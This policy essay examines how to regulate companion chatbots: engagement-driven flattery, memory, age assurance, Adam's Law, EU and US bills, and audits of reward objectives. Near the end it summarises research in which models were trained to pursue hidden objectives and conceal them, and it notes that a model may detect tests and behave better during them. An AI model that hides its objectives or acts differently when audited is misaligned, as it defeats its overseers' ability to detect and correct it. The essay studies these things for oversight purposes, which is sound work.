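One argument for New York's approach is that an operator could use a broad safety exception to remember everything, since almost any fact about a child's mood, friends or sleep might one day be relevant to safety. A narrower exception could solve much of this problem by letting the operator store only a warning that the child had disclosed a risk. A separate safety system would use the warning to offer help sooner. The model that writes the companion's ordinary replies would never receive it, so that model could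 not use the disclosure to seem closer to the child. Someone would still have to decide when the warning expires, because otherwise a joke that the system misunderstood could affect the child's conversations for years.

### Offering a different objective

A real equivalent of the chronological feed would let users choose a chatbot with a different objective. Milli and colleagues tested something like this for feeds with a timeline that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. A chatbot provider could train one model on immediate approval and another on whether people still thought the advice was good a month later, then tell users which was which.

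No major provider appears to offer a choice described in these terms. Some let users choose a style, and ChatGPT has had preset personalities since 2025. A style setting can make replies shorter or more candid, but usually by giving the same model different instructions. Providers also let customers choose between differently trained models, but they present the choice as one of speed, price or ability.

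Two techniques from earlier experiments could offer more than a change of instructions. With a steering vector like Kirk and colleagues', a company could let users adjust the chatbot's warmth without training a second model. With Chai's method of scoring several finished replies, users could choose which qualities score highest. If each reply had an 82% chance of being flattering, picking a candid one whenever possible would reduce flattery to about 45% with four replies and 4% with 16. This assumes that the replies are independent and that the software can recognize candor. Generating 16 replies to send one would also cost more.

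Letting people choose between models would not guarantee that they chose the candid one. The users who wanted GPT-4o back may have valued its manner for good reasons, but their preference does not show that it gave them better advice.

### Who should have to act

EDRi objects to making users protect themselves. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), EDRi adviser Domínguez de Olazábal criticizes the DFA for requiring little more than an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its public consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents are unlikely to represent consumers in general, since they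 chose to respond and already wanted regulation.

Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners. Companies could make the controls annoying, and people's frustration would then become an argument for weakening the law. A company might also defend a manipulative feature by pointing out that users could have turned it off. The dispute over Meta's feed supports the first concern, because users had a legal right to switch and it still took a lawsuit to make their choice last.

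The case for choice is that people want different things from the same feature. Someone with a chronic illness may not want to explain it in every conversation, and someone else may not want the company to keep any record of it. For children, ITIF argues that parental controls can reflect differences between families better than uniform restrictions. The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta, but it also treated choice as valuable in itself and described users' freedom to choose a recommendation system as fundamental to how they gather information.

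These arguments work better for memory than for sycophancy. People can usually tell whether they want a chatbot to remember their illness, and if it asked them clearly at first use, they could decide without searching through settings. But participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described the chatbot that flattered them as objective. Someone who believes that has no reason to look for a more candid model, so the people who would benefit most from switching may be the least likely to do it.

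## Age checks, time limits and parental controls for minors

The people who most need a more candid chatbot may never look for one, so legislators have made a safer version the default, but only for children. They also started with children when they regulated feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, California's SB 976 and Australia's age limit all protect minors and leave adults' feeds unchanged.

Legislators have good reasons to begin with children. ITIF opposes much of this legislation but accepts that children and adolescents are still learning to regulate themselves, and that they don't fully grasp long-term consequences until about 15 or 16. Parents already restrict what children do, so a law that helps them do so is easier to defend than one that overrides adults' choices. The cases that alarmed legislators often involved teenagers, such as Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued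 OpenAI after his death in 2025.

Adults get much less protection. On turning 18, a Californian loses the time limits, the restrictions on flattery and the locked settings. The state's chatbot statutes then guarantee little more than a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a protocol for suicidal users. Yet the best evidence of harm comes from experiments on adults, run by Cheng and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues.

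### How operators establish age

The simplest form of age assurance is to ask users for their date of birth. Ofcom found in 2022 that a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile were registered as adults because they had given a false one.

California will mostly rely on phones and computers instead. Eichen and Leong explain that under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

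A website opened in a browser may get no such signal. The operator must then meet the standard in California's social media law, for which the attorney general proposed regulations in May 2026. The draft allows facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic techniques that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It rejects self-declaration, whereas the Digital Age Assurance Act doesn't require proof of the age entered on the device. A 14-year-old who sets up a phone with a false birth date could therefore count as an adult in ChatGPT's app but have to pass a face scan on its website.

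Face scans make mistakes near the age limit. In 2025 trials for the Australian government, they estimated people's ages to within 18 months in about 85% of cases, according to news reports at the time. Yoti, a large age estimation company, gives a rate of 99.3% in its documents for recognizing 13- to 17-year-olds as under 25. ITIF cites this figure, but recognizing teenagers as under 25 is much easier than recognizing them as under 18.

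Companies often set the threshold for estimated age above 18 to allow for errors, but this affects adults whose estimated age falls below it. If a program's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, its estimates are wrong by about two years on average.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 34% | 21% |
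| 21 | 5% | 66% |

A higher threshold keeps out most 17-year-olds but sends two thirds of 20-year-olds to another check, usually an identity document. Documents are more accurate, but not every adult has one, and someone has to process them and may store them. In 2025, hackers obtained about 70,000 images of government IDs that Discord users had submitted, many to appeal decisions about their age.

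### When the operator doesn't know

Adam's Law lets operators either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, according to the text that GovBuddy reproduces. If they choose the second option, they can't loosen a user's default settings until they actually know that the user isn't a child. New York's S9051B has a similar effect, because the twelve prohibited features stay off for anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked.

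Most state chatbot laws protect minors only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. California and New York reverse this incentive, because a company has to check adults' ages before it can offer them the unrestricted version. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Judging by the state attorney general's draft rules, largely the same methods will satisfy both Colorado and California.

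Age checks burden adults who refuse a face scan or lack identification. California's second option could limit them to two hours a day. But an adult in New York who wanted a less flattering chatbot could decline to prove their age, as long as the company still served unverified users.

A company may prefer to exclude children. In California, an operator that does so must still check users' ages and publish how it checks them, but it avoids most of the law's other duties, including risk assessments and parental controls. Exclusion becomes more attractive as these duties become stricter, especially for a company with few young users.

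### The settings in Adam's Law

From July 2027, a companion chatbot that admits children in California must start with these settings:

- A child can spend at most one hour in a single continuous session.
- A child can spend at most two hours a day on all the companion chatbots the operator controls.
- Push notifications are off.
- Persistent memory is off, with the exceptions for older teenagers and for safety.

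Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If no parent links an account, the settings stay as they are, even for a 17-year-old. Parents can raise or remove the limits and can block access completely for a child under 16. The operator must actively promote the controls to parents and, by 2028, test whether samples of parents and children can find and use them.

The time limits are looser than they look. The law sets no minimum break between sessions, so an operator might let a child start a new one after a minute. The two-hour daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day. Early reports also gave two hours a day as the average for active users of Character.AI, so many regular users would never reach the limit.

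A time limit could also cut a child off during a crisis. Adam's Law requires timely crisis support, but the time limits have no exception for a child who is describing suicidal thoughts when the second hour ends. A sensible operator would keep a way to reach the crisis line on the screen after the companion stops replying.

The advertising rules mainly restrict how operators use children's data. Operators can't show children ads based on their activity on other companies' services, or target them using personal information from a chat. They can show age-appropriate ads based on the child's age, approximate location and device, and on any goods or services the child expresses interest in during the session. They can't use this information to build a profile, and they must label every ad. A child who asks a companion about running shoes could see a labeled ad for running shoes. Because each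 additional ad can earn the operator money, it still gains from a longer conversation, up to the time limit.

### What happened when feeds tried these tools

In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit that teenagers could pass by entering a passcode. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, which NPR reported on in 2024.

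Adam's Law is stricter, because the child can't dismiss the limit. The closest precedent is China's 2019 rule that restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. But they could not separate minors from adults in the data, so a change among children may have been too small to show up in the total.

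Few families use optional parental controls. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Some parents may not know that their children use a service at all. In the French survey that Galissaire describes, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose chatbots weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%.

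These numbers strongly support locked defaults. A child whose parents did nothing had no parental supervision on Instagram and Snapchat, but under Adam's Law that child keeps the strictest settings. The weakness of locked defaults is that a parent may get involved only because the child keeps asking for more time.

Some users also get around age limits. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began in December 2025, and by mid-January platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The regulator later reported that many children still had accounts or had opened new ones. When the United Kingdom began requiring age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, Proton, whose software can disguise a user's location, reported that sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. Some people passed Discord's face scan with images of a video game character.

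A limit that halved the number of children using a service could do a lot of good even though the other half still got in, so circumvention alone doesn't show that a limit has failed. But the children who work hardest to get around a limit on AI companions may be the ones most attached to them, and a child whose account gave a false adult age would lose every protection at once.

### What companies did first

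In October 2025, before any American law required it to exclude children, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered that limit. They could still create stories and videos with the characters. The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, although that figure depended on the ages people had given.

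Earlier the same month, California's governor had vetoed AB 1064, which ITIF describes as a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s. Character.AI, which was facing lawsuits from families, voluntarily adopted much of what the bill would have required.

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a different version. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and in January 2026 began rolling out age prediction, which uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day its owner is active. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version with more filters. An adult placed there by mistake can take a selfie to prove their age. According to ITIF, Meta let teenagers use its AI characters only with a parent's approval.

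Age prediction spares most people an identity check, which is why ITIF considers AI estimation better for privacy. It also means a company analyzes everyone's behavior to identify the users it should treat more carefully. OpenAI needs no extra data from most users, but they can't easily tell why it classified them as it did.

### Europe's proposal

The European Commission has proposed age limits for social media but not for chatbots. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU KIDS Act would bar children under 13 from having their own social media accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 would get a parent-managed "mini account" with a limit of one hour a day, and from 15 they could open an account themselves.

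The European Parliament had taken a stricter position, calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if a parent consents (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Because the KIDS Act needs Parliament's agreement, Parliament could still try to add an age limit for companions.

For chatbots, the Commission relies on design duties. According to Galissaire, these apply unless the provider has used age assurance to establish that the user is over 18. Europe would therefore treat unverified users much as California and New York do. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

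Stanciuc describes the proposal as switching AI companions off by default for minors, which fits the rule that social networks, video platforms and games may not activate embedded bots automatically. A child can still download a standalone companion, though Article 14's limits on simulated relationships would apply to it. Treating the two differently makes sense because a child who opens Snapchat to message friends hasn't asked for a companion. But Galissaire reports that 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it, and a rule about embedded bots doesn't cover those who use a separate app.

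### The federal bills

Three bills in the US Senate take different approaches to age. None has become law.

| Bill | Progress | If the user's age is unknown | Main rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Introduced October 2025; passed committee unanimously in April 2026 | The company must verify it | No AI companions under 18 |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced April 2026 | No duty to check | Family account under 13; parental consent from 13 to 17 |
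| SAFE KIDS Act | Introduced June 2026 | The company must treat the user as a child | Parental settings; no advertising |

The U.S. Senate's CHATBOT Act (*Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026) applies only if a company knows that a user is a minor or if the circumstances make this reasonably clear. It expressly does not require age verification. Through a family account, parents can limit the child's time on the chatbot, turn off notifications and rewards, decide how long the chatbot may use what the child has told it, and read a full record of every conversation.

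The default for each setting must be the most protective option, but the bill doesn't specify any number of minutes for time limits, so in principle a company could comply by offering a choice between a four-hour and a five-hour limit. The bill also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. This would probably exclude a companion inside Instagram or a game, whereas the European proposal has extra rules for those products.

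The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids’ Informed Digital Safety Act*, or SAFE KIDS Act, is closer to California's law. Companies would have to estimate users' ages and periodically recheck accounts. If two signals conflicted, they would have to use the younger age. They would also have to remind children at least every 30 minutes that the chatbot is an AI, and could not advertise to them, including through product placement in conversation. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), the sponsors were responding to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support. John Curtis and Adam Schiff, who introduced the bill, are also among the sponsors of the CHATBOT Act, although the two bills treat unknown ages in opposite ways.

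In June 2026 the House passed its own package, also called the KIDS Act but unrelated to the European one. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless". The two chambers would have to settle these differences before anything could become law.

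### The dispute over stronger defaults

Child-safety groups want companies to make a product safe before children can use it. In the 5Rights Foundation's *EU says tech firms must prove safety before accessing children*, executive director Leanda Barrington-Leach welcomes a shift away from asking children and parents to manage the risks themselves. The group wants this principle to apply to every digital service that children can access. The low use of parental controls supports its case, because these controls only help children whose parents are attentive enough to use them.

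Privacy advocates answer that protecting children this way requires checking everyone's age. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this argument about the House package in a post collected on Techdirt's *kids act* page. The online safety part of the package includes a disclaimer that it does not require age verification. But Mullin predicts that many companies, faced with different age rules for different services, would decide it is legally safest to check all their users. That outcome is almost certain in California and New York, where the only alternative is to give every unverified adult the children's version.

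In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) also objects to the Senate's approach. ITIF shares part of this concern. It likes the bill's emphasis on parents but warns that complete chat logs could endanger children whose parents don't have their interests at heart, and that older teenagers need privacy to ask about sexuality, health or relationships. California's law seems better on this point, since it lets parents adjust limits without requiring the operator to show them conversations. It allows the operator to warn a parent if it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the warning could put the child in serious danger.

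ITIF objects to bans mainly because children would lose something useful. It cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that more than 122 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals. A chatbot is available at night and costs little or nothing. But a distressed child may lose less from a ban on companion products than from a ban on general-purpose chatbots, because JCOTS found companions much worse at handling adolescents' mental health emergencies.

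ITIF would replace universal age checks with an opt-in signal that parents turn on once for each device and that apps would have to respect. Other users would not have to prove their age. California's device signal is similar but compulsory, so it also covers families who never think about the setting. Many parents would probably never turn on an opt-in signal, which is also the problem with Snapchat's parental controls.

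ITIF argues that banning targeted ads would reduce the supply of free services, which would hurt poorer families most. California's rule addresses much of this concern by allowing contextual ads. The SAFE KIDS Act would not allow them, so a company would have to fund its service for children through subscriptions or money from adults.

### What a time cap does to the reward

A time cap limits how long a child can use a chatbot. It may also change what the developer trains the chatbot to do, depending on how the developer measures engagement.

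Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model by average session length. Without a cap, sessions average 40 minutes with the candid version and 80 with the flattering one. If users are equally likely to stop at any moment, a one-hour cap reduces these averages to about 31 and 42 minutes, so the flattering version's lead shrinks from 40 minutes to 11. But if the cap applies only to minors and they are a tenth of users, the lead across all users is still about 37 minutes. A developer that trained one model for everybody would have almost as much reason to make it flattering as before.

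Other signals would hardly change. Chai's reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking after each reply, which is as useful in the tenth minute as in the seventieth. A company could also respond to the cap by focusing on return visits, since a child who comes back every day for two hours is worth more to it than one who stays for five hours on a Saturday.

Time caps may still help. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time spent on impulse harms the user whatever the platform intends, so cutting it is worthwhile even if the platform's objective stays the same. But a cap applies to all use, impulsive or not. A one-hour limit ends a chemistry lesson as well as a compulsive role-play, unless a parent has changed the setting.

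Weiner (2026), in *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, calls for laws that address the causes of harm as well as its symptoms, and counts emotionally engaging design among the dangers. By that standard, time caps and silent notifications treat symptoms. The SAFE KIDS Act gets somewhat closer to a cause. It would let parents decide whether a company may train its chatbot on their child's personal information, and would bar companies from training on data collected while responding to a child in crisis. These rules would keep some children's reactions out of the reward used to train the chatbot, but it would still be trained on other users' reactions.

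## Auditing what a chatbot is rewarded for

A parent who refuses to let a company train on a child's conversations can't check whether the company complied, and neither can a regulator who sees only the chatbot's replies. The EU faced a similar problem with recommender feeds and made the largest services pay for independent audits. So far the auditors have revealed little about what those feeds maximize, although the law gives them enough access to find out.

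### Risk assessments, audits and data access

Very large platforms and search engines must assess their risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks. The yearly independent audit also covers these duties. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that if the auditor finds deficiencies, the company must take corrective measures and document them in an audit implementation report. In practice, a company can also decline to take the measures and give its reasons, as X did after its first audit.

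Under Article 40, regulators can ask a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Researchers who study systemic risks can request nonpublic data once a national regulator has vetted them. The European Commission's 2025 rules on these requests list A/B test results among the data researchers may seek. For a chatbot, such results could show whether a version won because it gave better answers or because people came back more often.

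ChatGPT is the first chatbot to fall under this system (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine confirm that risk assessments, audits and data access will apply to ChatGPT's search function. The first platforms published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028.

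### What the auditors of feeds examined

EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Solarova and colleagues examined the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial statements. It directs auditors to inspect records, watch procedures, interview staff, confirm facts with third parties and repeat some procedures themselves.

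These methods suit an accounting control, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, but a recommender system keeps retraining on new data. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not determine whether users' chosen settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

The auditors also left much of the law's meaning to the companies. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). EY copied the DSA's wording as its test of compliance and added Meta's definitions where these existed. The DSA bans ads based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. In Meta's audit, this meant the age the user had stated.

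Holznagel's most important finding is that EY, in its report on YouTube, gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's recommender system, and confirmed that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. An auditor could therefore verify that a feed uses watch time, as disclosed, without asking whether maximizing watch time harms anyone.

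Lack of access does not explain this, because companies must give their auditors all relevant data, including data about algorithms. But the Commission's audit rules require auditors to test an algorithm only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers had already supplied plenty of reasons for doubt. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the reports hardly mention the platforms' own data, such as ranking weights or user surveys. X's auditor had planned more substantial tests of the recommender system but lacked the resources to run them.

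*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. A company could even receive a better conclusion when its auditor disclosed less. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok received unfavorable conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion, saying it had validated the sorting of users into minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy" but giving no accuracy figures.

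Auditors were especially cautious about systemic risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For four platforms under investigation by the Commission, they gave no conclusion on the systemic risk duties, on the grounds that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen.

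X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the exception. It faulted X for failing to properly assess how its recommender system affected systemic risks, even though the Commission was already investigating. X rejected the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but other auditors may conclude that they will lose clients if they criticize them.

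Results appeared to improve in the second round of audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%. Recommender systems received no negative opinions, though many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weighted their parameters. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the audit system as maturing.

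Overall verdicts are not very informative. Google passed 331 of 352 obligations (94%) across five services, but a service received a negative verdict if it failed even one. Under this rule, a missing notice about a content decision affects the verdict as much as a feed that exploits compulsive users.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December, before the companies had published all of them. Google had added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The round also shows that auditors can challenge a client's reasoning. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites, but its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

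### Three levels of chatbot audit

An auditor could examine a chatbot's replies, the company's procedures, or the objective itself.

| Level | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs | Conversations with simulated users | How often the chatbot flatters, pressures or misleads them | Why it does so, or how it treats users unlike the simulated ones |
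| Reviewing documents and controls | Policies, risk assessments, test records and interviews | Whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them | Whether the procedures detect the harm |
| Examining the objective | Reward model, preference data, rater instructions and launch metrics | Which replies training favors and which versions the company prefers | How the finished chatbot behaves, or whether it harms anyone |

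Solarova and colleagues recommend the first approach for feeds, with auditors creating accounts that behave like particular kinds of users, such as teenagers, and recording what the platform shows them. For chatbots, another language model could play a lonely 15-year-old who returns every evening for a month. The auditor could then count how often the chatbot pleads with the teenager to stay, and run the same script with an adult to see whether the chatbot treats minors differently.

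Auditing with simulated users requires no cooperation from the company, but it can miss rare problems. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful encouragement to 2% of its users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. An auditor who simulates 100 users at random has a 13% chance of including none of that 2%. With 200 users the chance falls to about 2%, but only if the simulated users give the same clues as the real ones. Companies also run several versions of a chatbot at once, so the auditor may not test the one that caused complaints. A model may also detect a test and behave better during it.

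A review of documents and controls is close to what the DSA's auditors did. It can reveal that a company skipped a test, ignored a warning or let the growth team overrule the safety team. It also covers the whole audit period, whereas a test of replies covers only the versions available at the time of the test.

The GPT-4o update illustrates the main weakness of auditing a company's process. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had a release process and followed it, but that process did not measure sycophancy. To catch the problem, the auditor would have had to judge whether the tests were adequate, a kind of judgment that most DSA auditors avoided.

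An auditor who examined the objective could answer questions that disclosure leaves open. The auditor could check the preference data to see how often raters chose flattering replies and whether some groups chose them more than others. The raters' instructions would show what the company had asked them to reward. The auditor could also review past launch decisions in which a sycophancy test favored one version and retention favored another, and count how often the company followed each.

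### A test with 200 pairs of replies

Suppose an auditor gets access to the reward model behind Juniper, the invented companion whose maker published a reassuring disclosure. The auditor writes 200 prompts like those users send, with two replies to each. Both replies give the same facts and advice, but one adds a sentence praising the user and the other adds a neutral sentence of the same length. The lengths match because a reward model might give longer replies higher scores whatever they say.

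The reward model scores all 400 replies, and the auditor subtracts each neutral reply's score from that of its flattering twin. Suppose the average difference is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

1 / √200 ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval for the average therefore runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, so the auditor can be confident that the result isn't an accident of which prompts the test included. An advantage of 0.5 implies, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that people would choose the flattering reply 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 59% to 65%).

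This is good evidence that the reward model favors praise in conversations like these, since the replies in each pair differ in nothing else. It does not prove that Juniper flatters users 62% of the time. That depends on how often the model flattered them before RLHF and on β, the strength of the training. For a pair with the average difference, and with only these two replies to choose from, the formula for RLHF gives these rates:

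| β | Flattery if the starting model flattered 10% of the time | Flattery if it flattered 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 62% |
| 2 | 23% | 73% |
| 5 | 58% | 92% |

The deployed chatbot could differ from all of these. The developer may have combined this reward model with another that penalizes flattery, or instructed the finished chatbot to be candid. To find out, the auditor would also have to test Juniper's actual replies.

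An average can also hide the conversations that matter most. Suppose 180 of the pairs concern everyday subjects and have an average difference of 0.3, while 20 concern romantic relationships and average 2.3. The overall average and standard deviation can still be 0.5 and 1, but the implied preference for flattery is 57% on everyday subjects and 91% on relationships. Auditors who also test with simulated users can use this breakdown to choose which conversations to simulate.

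The auditor also needs to compare the half point for praise with the penalty for a serious factual error. If the same reward model deducts 3 points for the error, praise may seldom change which reply scores higher. If it deducts only 0.3, a flattering reply with the error would usually outscore an accurate one without the praise. The auditor could measure the penalty with another 200 pairs that differ only in accuracy.

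A dishonest company could give the auditor a less objectionable reward model than the one it used in training. To detect this, the auditor could pick replies at random from the training logs and score them again with the supplied model. If the new scores don't match the recorded ones, the company has supplied a different model or altered the logs.

Even if the difference is zero, choosing versions by retention can still favor flattery, so the auditor also needs the launch metrics. If the developer had another model grade replies during training, the auditor could run the same pairs through that grader.

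Shi and colleagues want regulators to require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics. Regulators could verify this separation only by auditing the chatbot's objective. Shi and colleagues also propose that major companies publish independent audits of whether people who use AI heavily for emotional support tend to be lonelier or have less human contact. These audits would measure outcomes that can't be learned from inspecting a reward model, but a correlation alone would not establish whether the chatbot caused them.

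### Searching for a hidden objective

The test of 200 pairs works because the auditor already suspects flattery. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined whether investigators could find a model's objective without knowing what to look for.

The researchers first gave a model the objective of pleasing reward models, which is close to what this kind of audit examines. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits.

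Four teams had three days to investigate a model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data all found its objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams searched the data for suspicious documents and got the model to reveal information. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Some of these features concerned reward model biases.

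With only four teams and one model, the experiment can't show how often each kind of access would succeed. The three winning teams had both the model and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The search was also easier than a real one, because the documents described the biases in plain words. A company's preference data would contain thousands of separate choices, and nobody would have written down that those choices favor flattery.

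Anthropic has since tried to automate such audits. In July 2025 it reported that an AI agent given the same model, but not its training data, found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

*AuditBench*, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published in 2026, provides a broader test. Its 56 models have hidden behaviors of 14 kinds, including sycophantic deference to users, and don't disclose them when asked. The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools, and it did best with those that generated many varied prompts for the model and needed no access to its internals. Some tools that seemed effective on their own did little to help the agent.

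This is evidence that testing from outside can be useful. But the agent was looking for strange behavior, which can show up in conversation. An auditor would need the company's records to tell whether the behavior came from thumbs-up data, paid raters or the choice among versions.

### California's child safety audit

Adam's Law will require a risk assessment and an audit, according to the statute's text on GovBuddy. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize any evaluations of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The operator must describe its methods and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why it ran no other evaluations.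 It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later. Further audits are due every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that sell only companions, though they must still carry out the risk assessments.

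In California, the full audit report is confidential. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days and publishes a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can request the full report "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets. Parents in California will therefore see less of an audit than readers of the DSA's reports do.

The law defines the audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed for compliance. Auditors must describe the operator's policies, its measures against harm and the tests of whether these work. They can see all documentation they reasonably need, though the operator may make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. The law does not require them to examine the reward model, the preference data, the raters' instructions or the launch metrics. An operator could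 pass by showing that it has a tested filter for excessive praise, while training the underlying model to produce that praise.

An auditor might still be able to examine the objective. The law requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery, and the auditor could argue that a measure isn't reasonable if the operator's own reward works against it. The reward model test would then be part of checking whether the measure is effective. The operator could reply that the law governs what the chatbot does with children, not how the company trained it.

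An earlier draft of the bill would have given auditors a better reason to ask what a chatbot is rewarded for. It defined sycophancy as validating users' preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evidence about purpose would naturally include rewards and launch decisions. The draft also called for annual audits, a yearly public report by the attorney general and access for qualified researchers to anonymized audit data. The legislature dropped all of these. However, a definition based on engagement could have missed a chatbot trained for approval, as Meta's was in the experiment with Love reactions.

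California has focused more on who the auditors are. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a separate law that sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. They may not have financial or business ties that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. But the operator still chooses and pays the auditor, so these rules don't prevent it from replacing a critical one, as X did.

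Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the passage of AB 1405 appears to bring the shorter one into force. That version omits the detailed independence rules, presumably because AB 1405 supplies them. But if an operator finishes its first audit in December 2028, the duty to use a registered auditor will not yet have begun, which may leave a gap in the independence rules for that audit.

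### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

A regulator can also demand information directly. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

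The orders asked how the companies make money from engagement, process what users write, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children before and after release. A full answer about engagement might describe launch metrics, and an answer about how a chatbot generates its replies might mention training. Companies can't simply decline to answer, as they could with a researcher.

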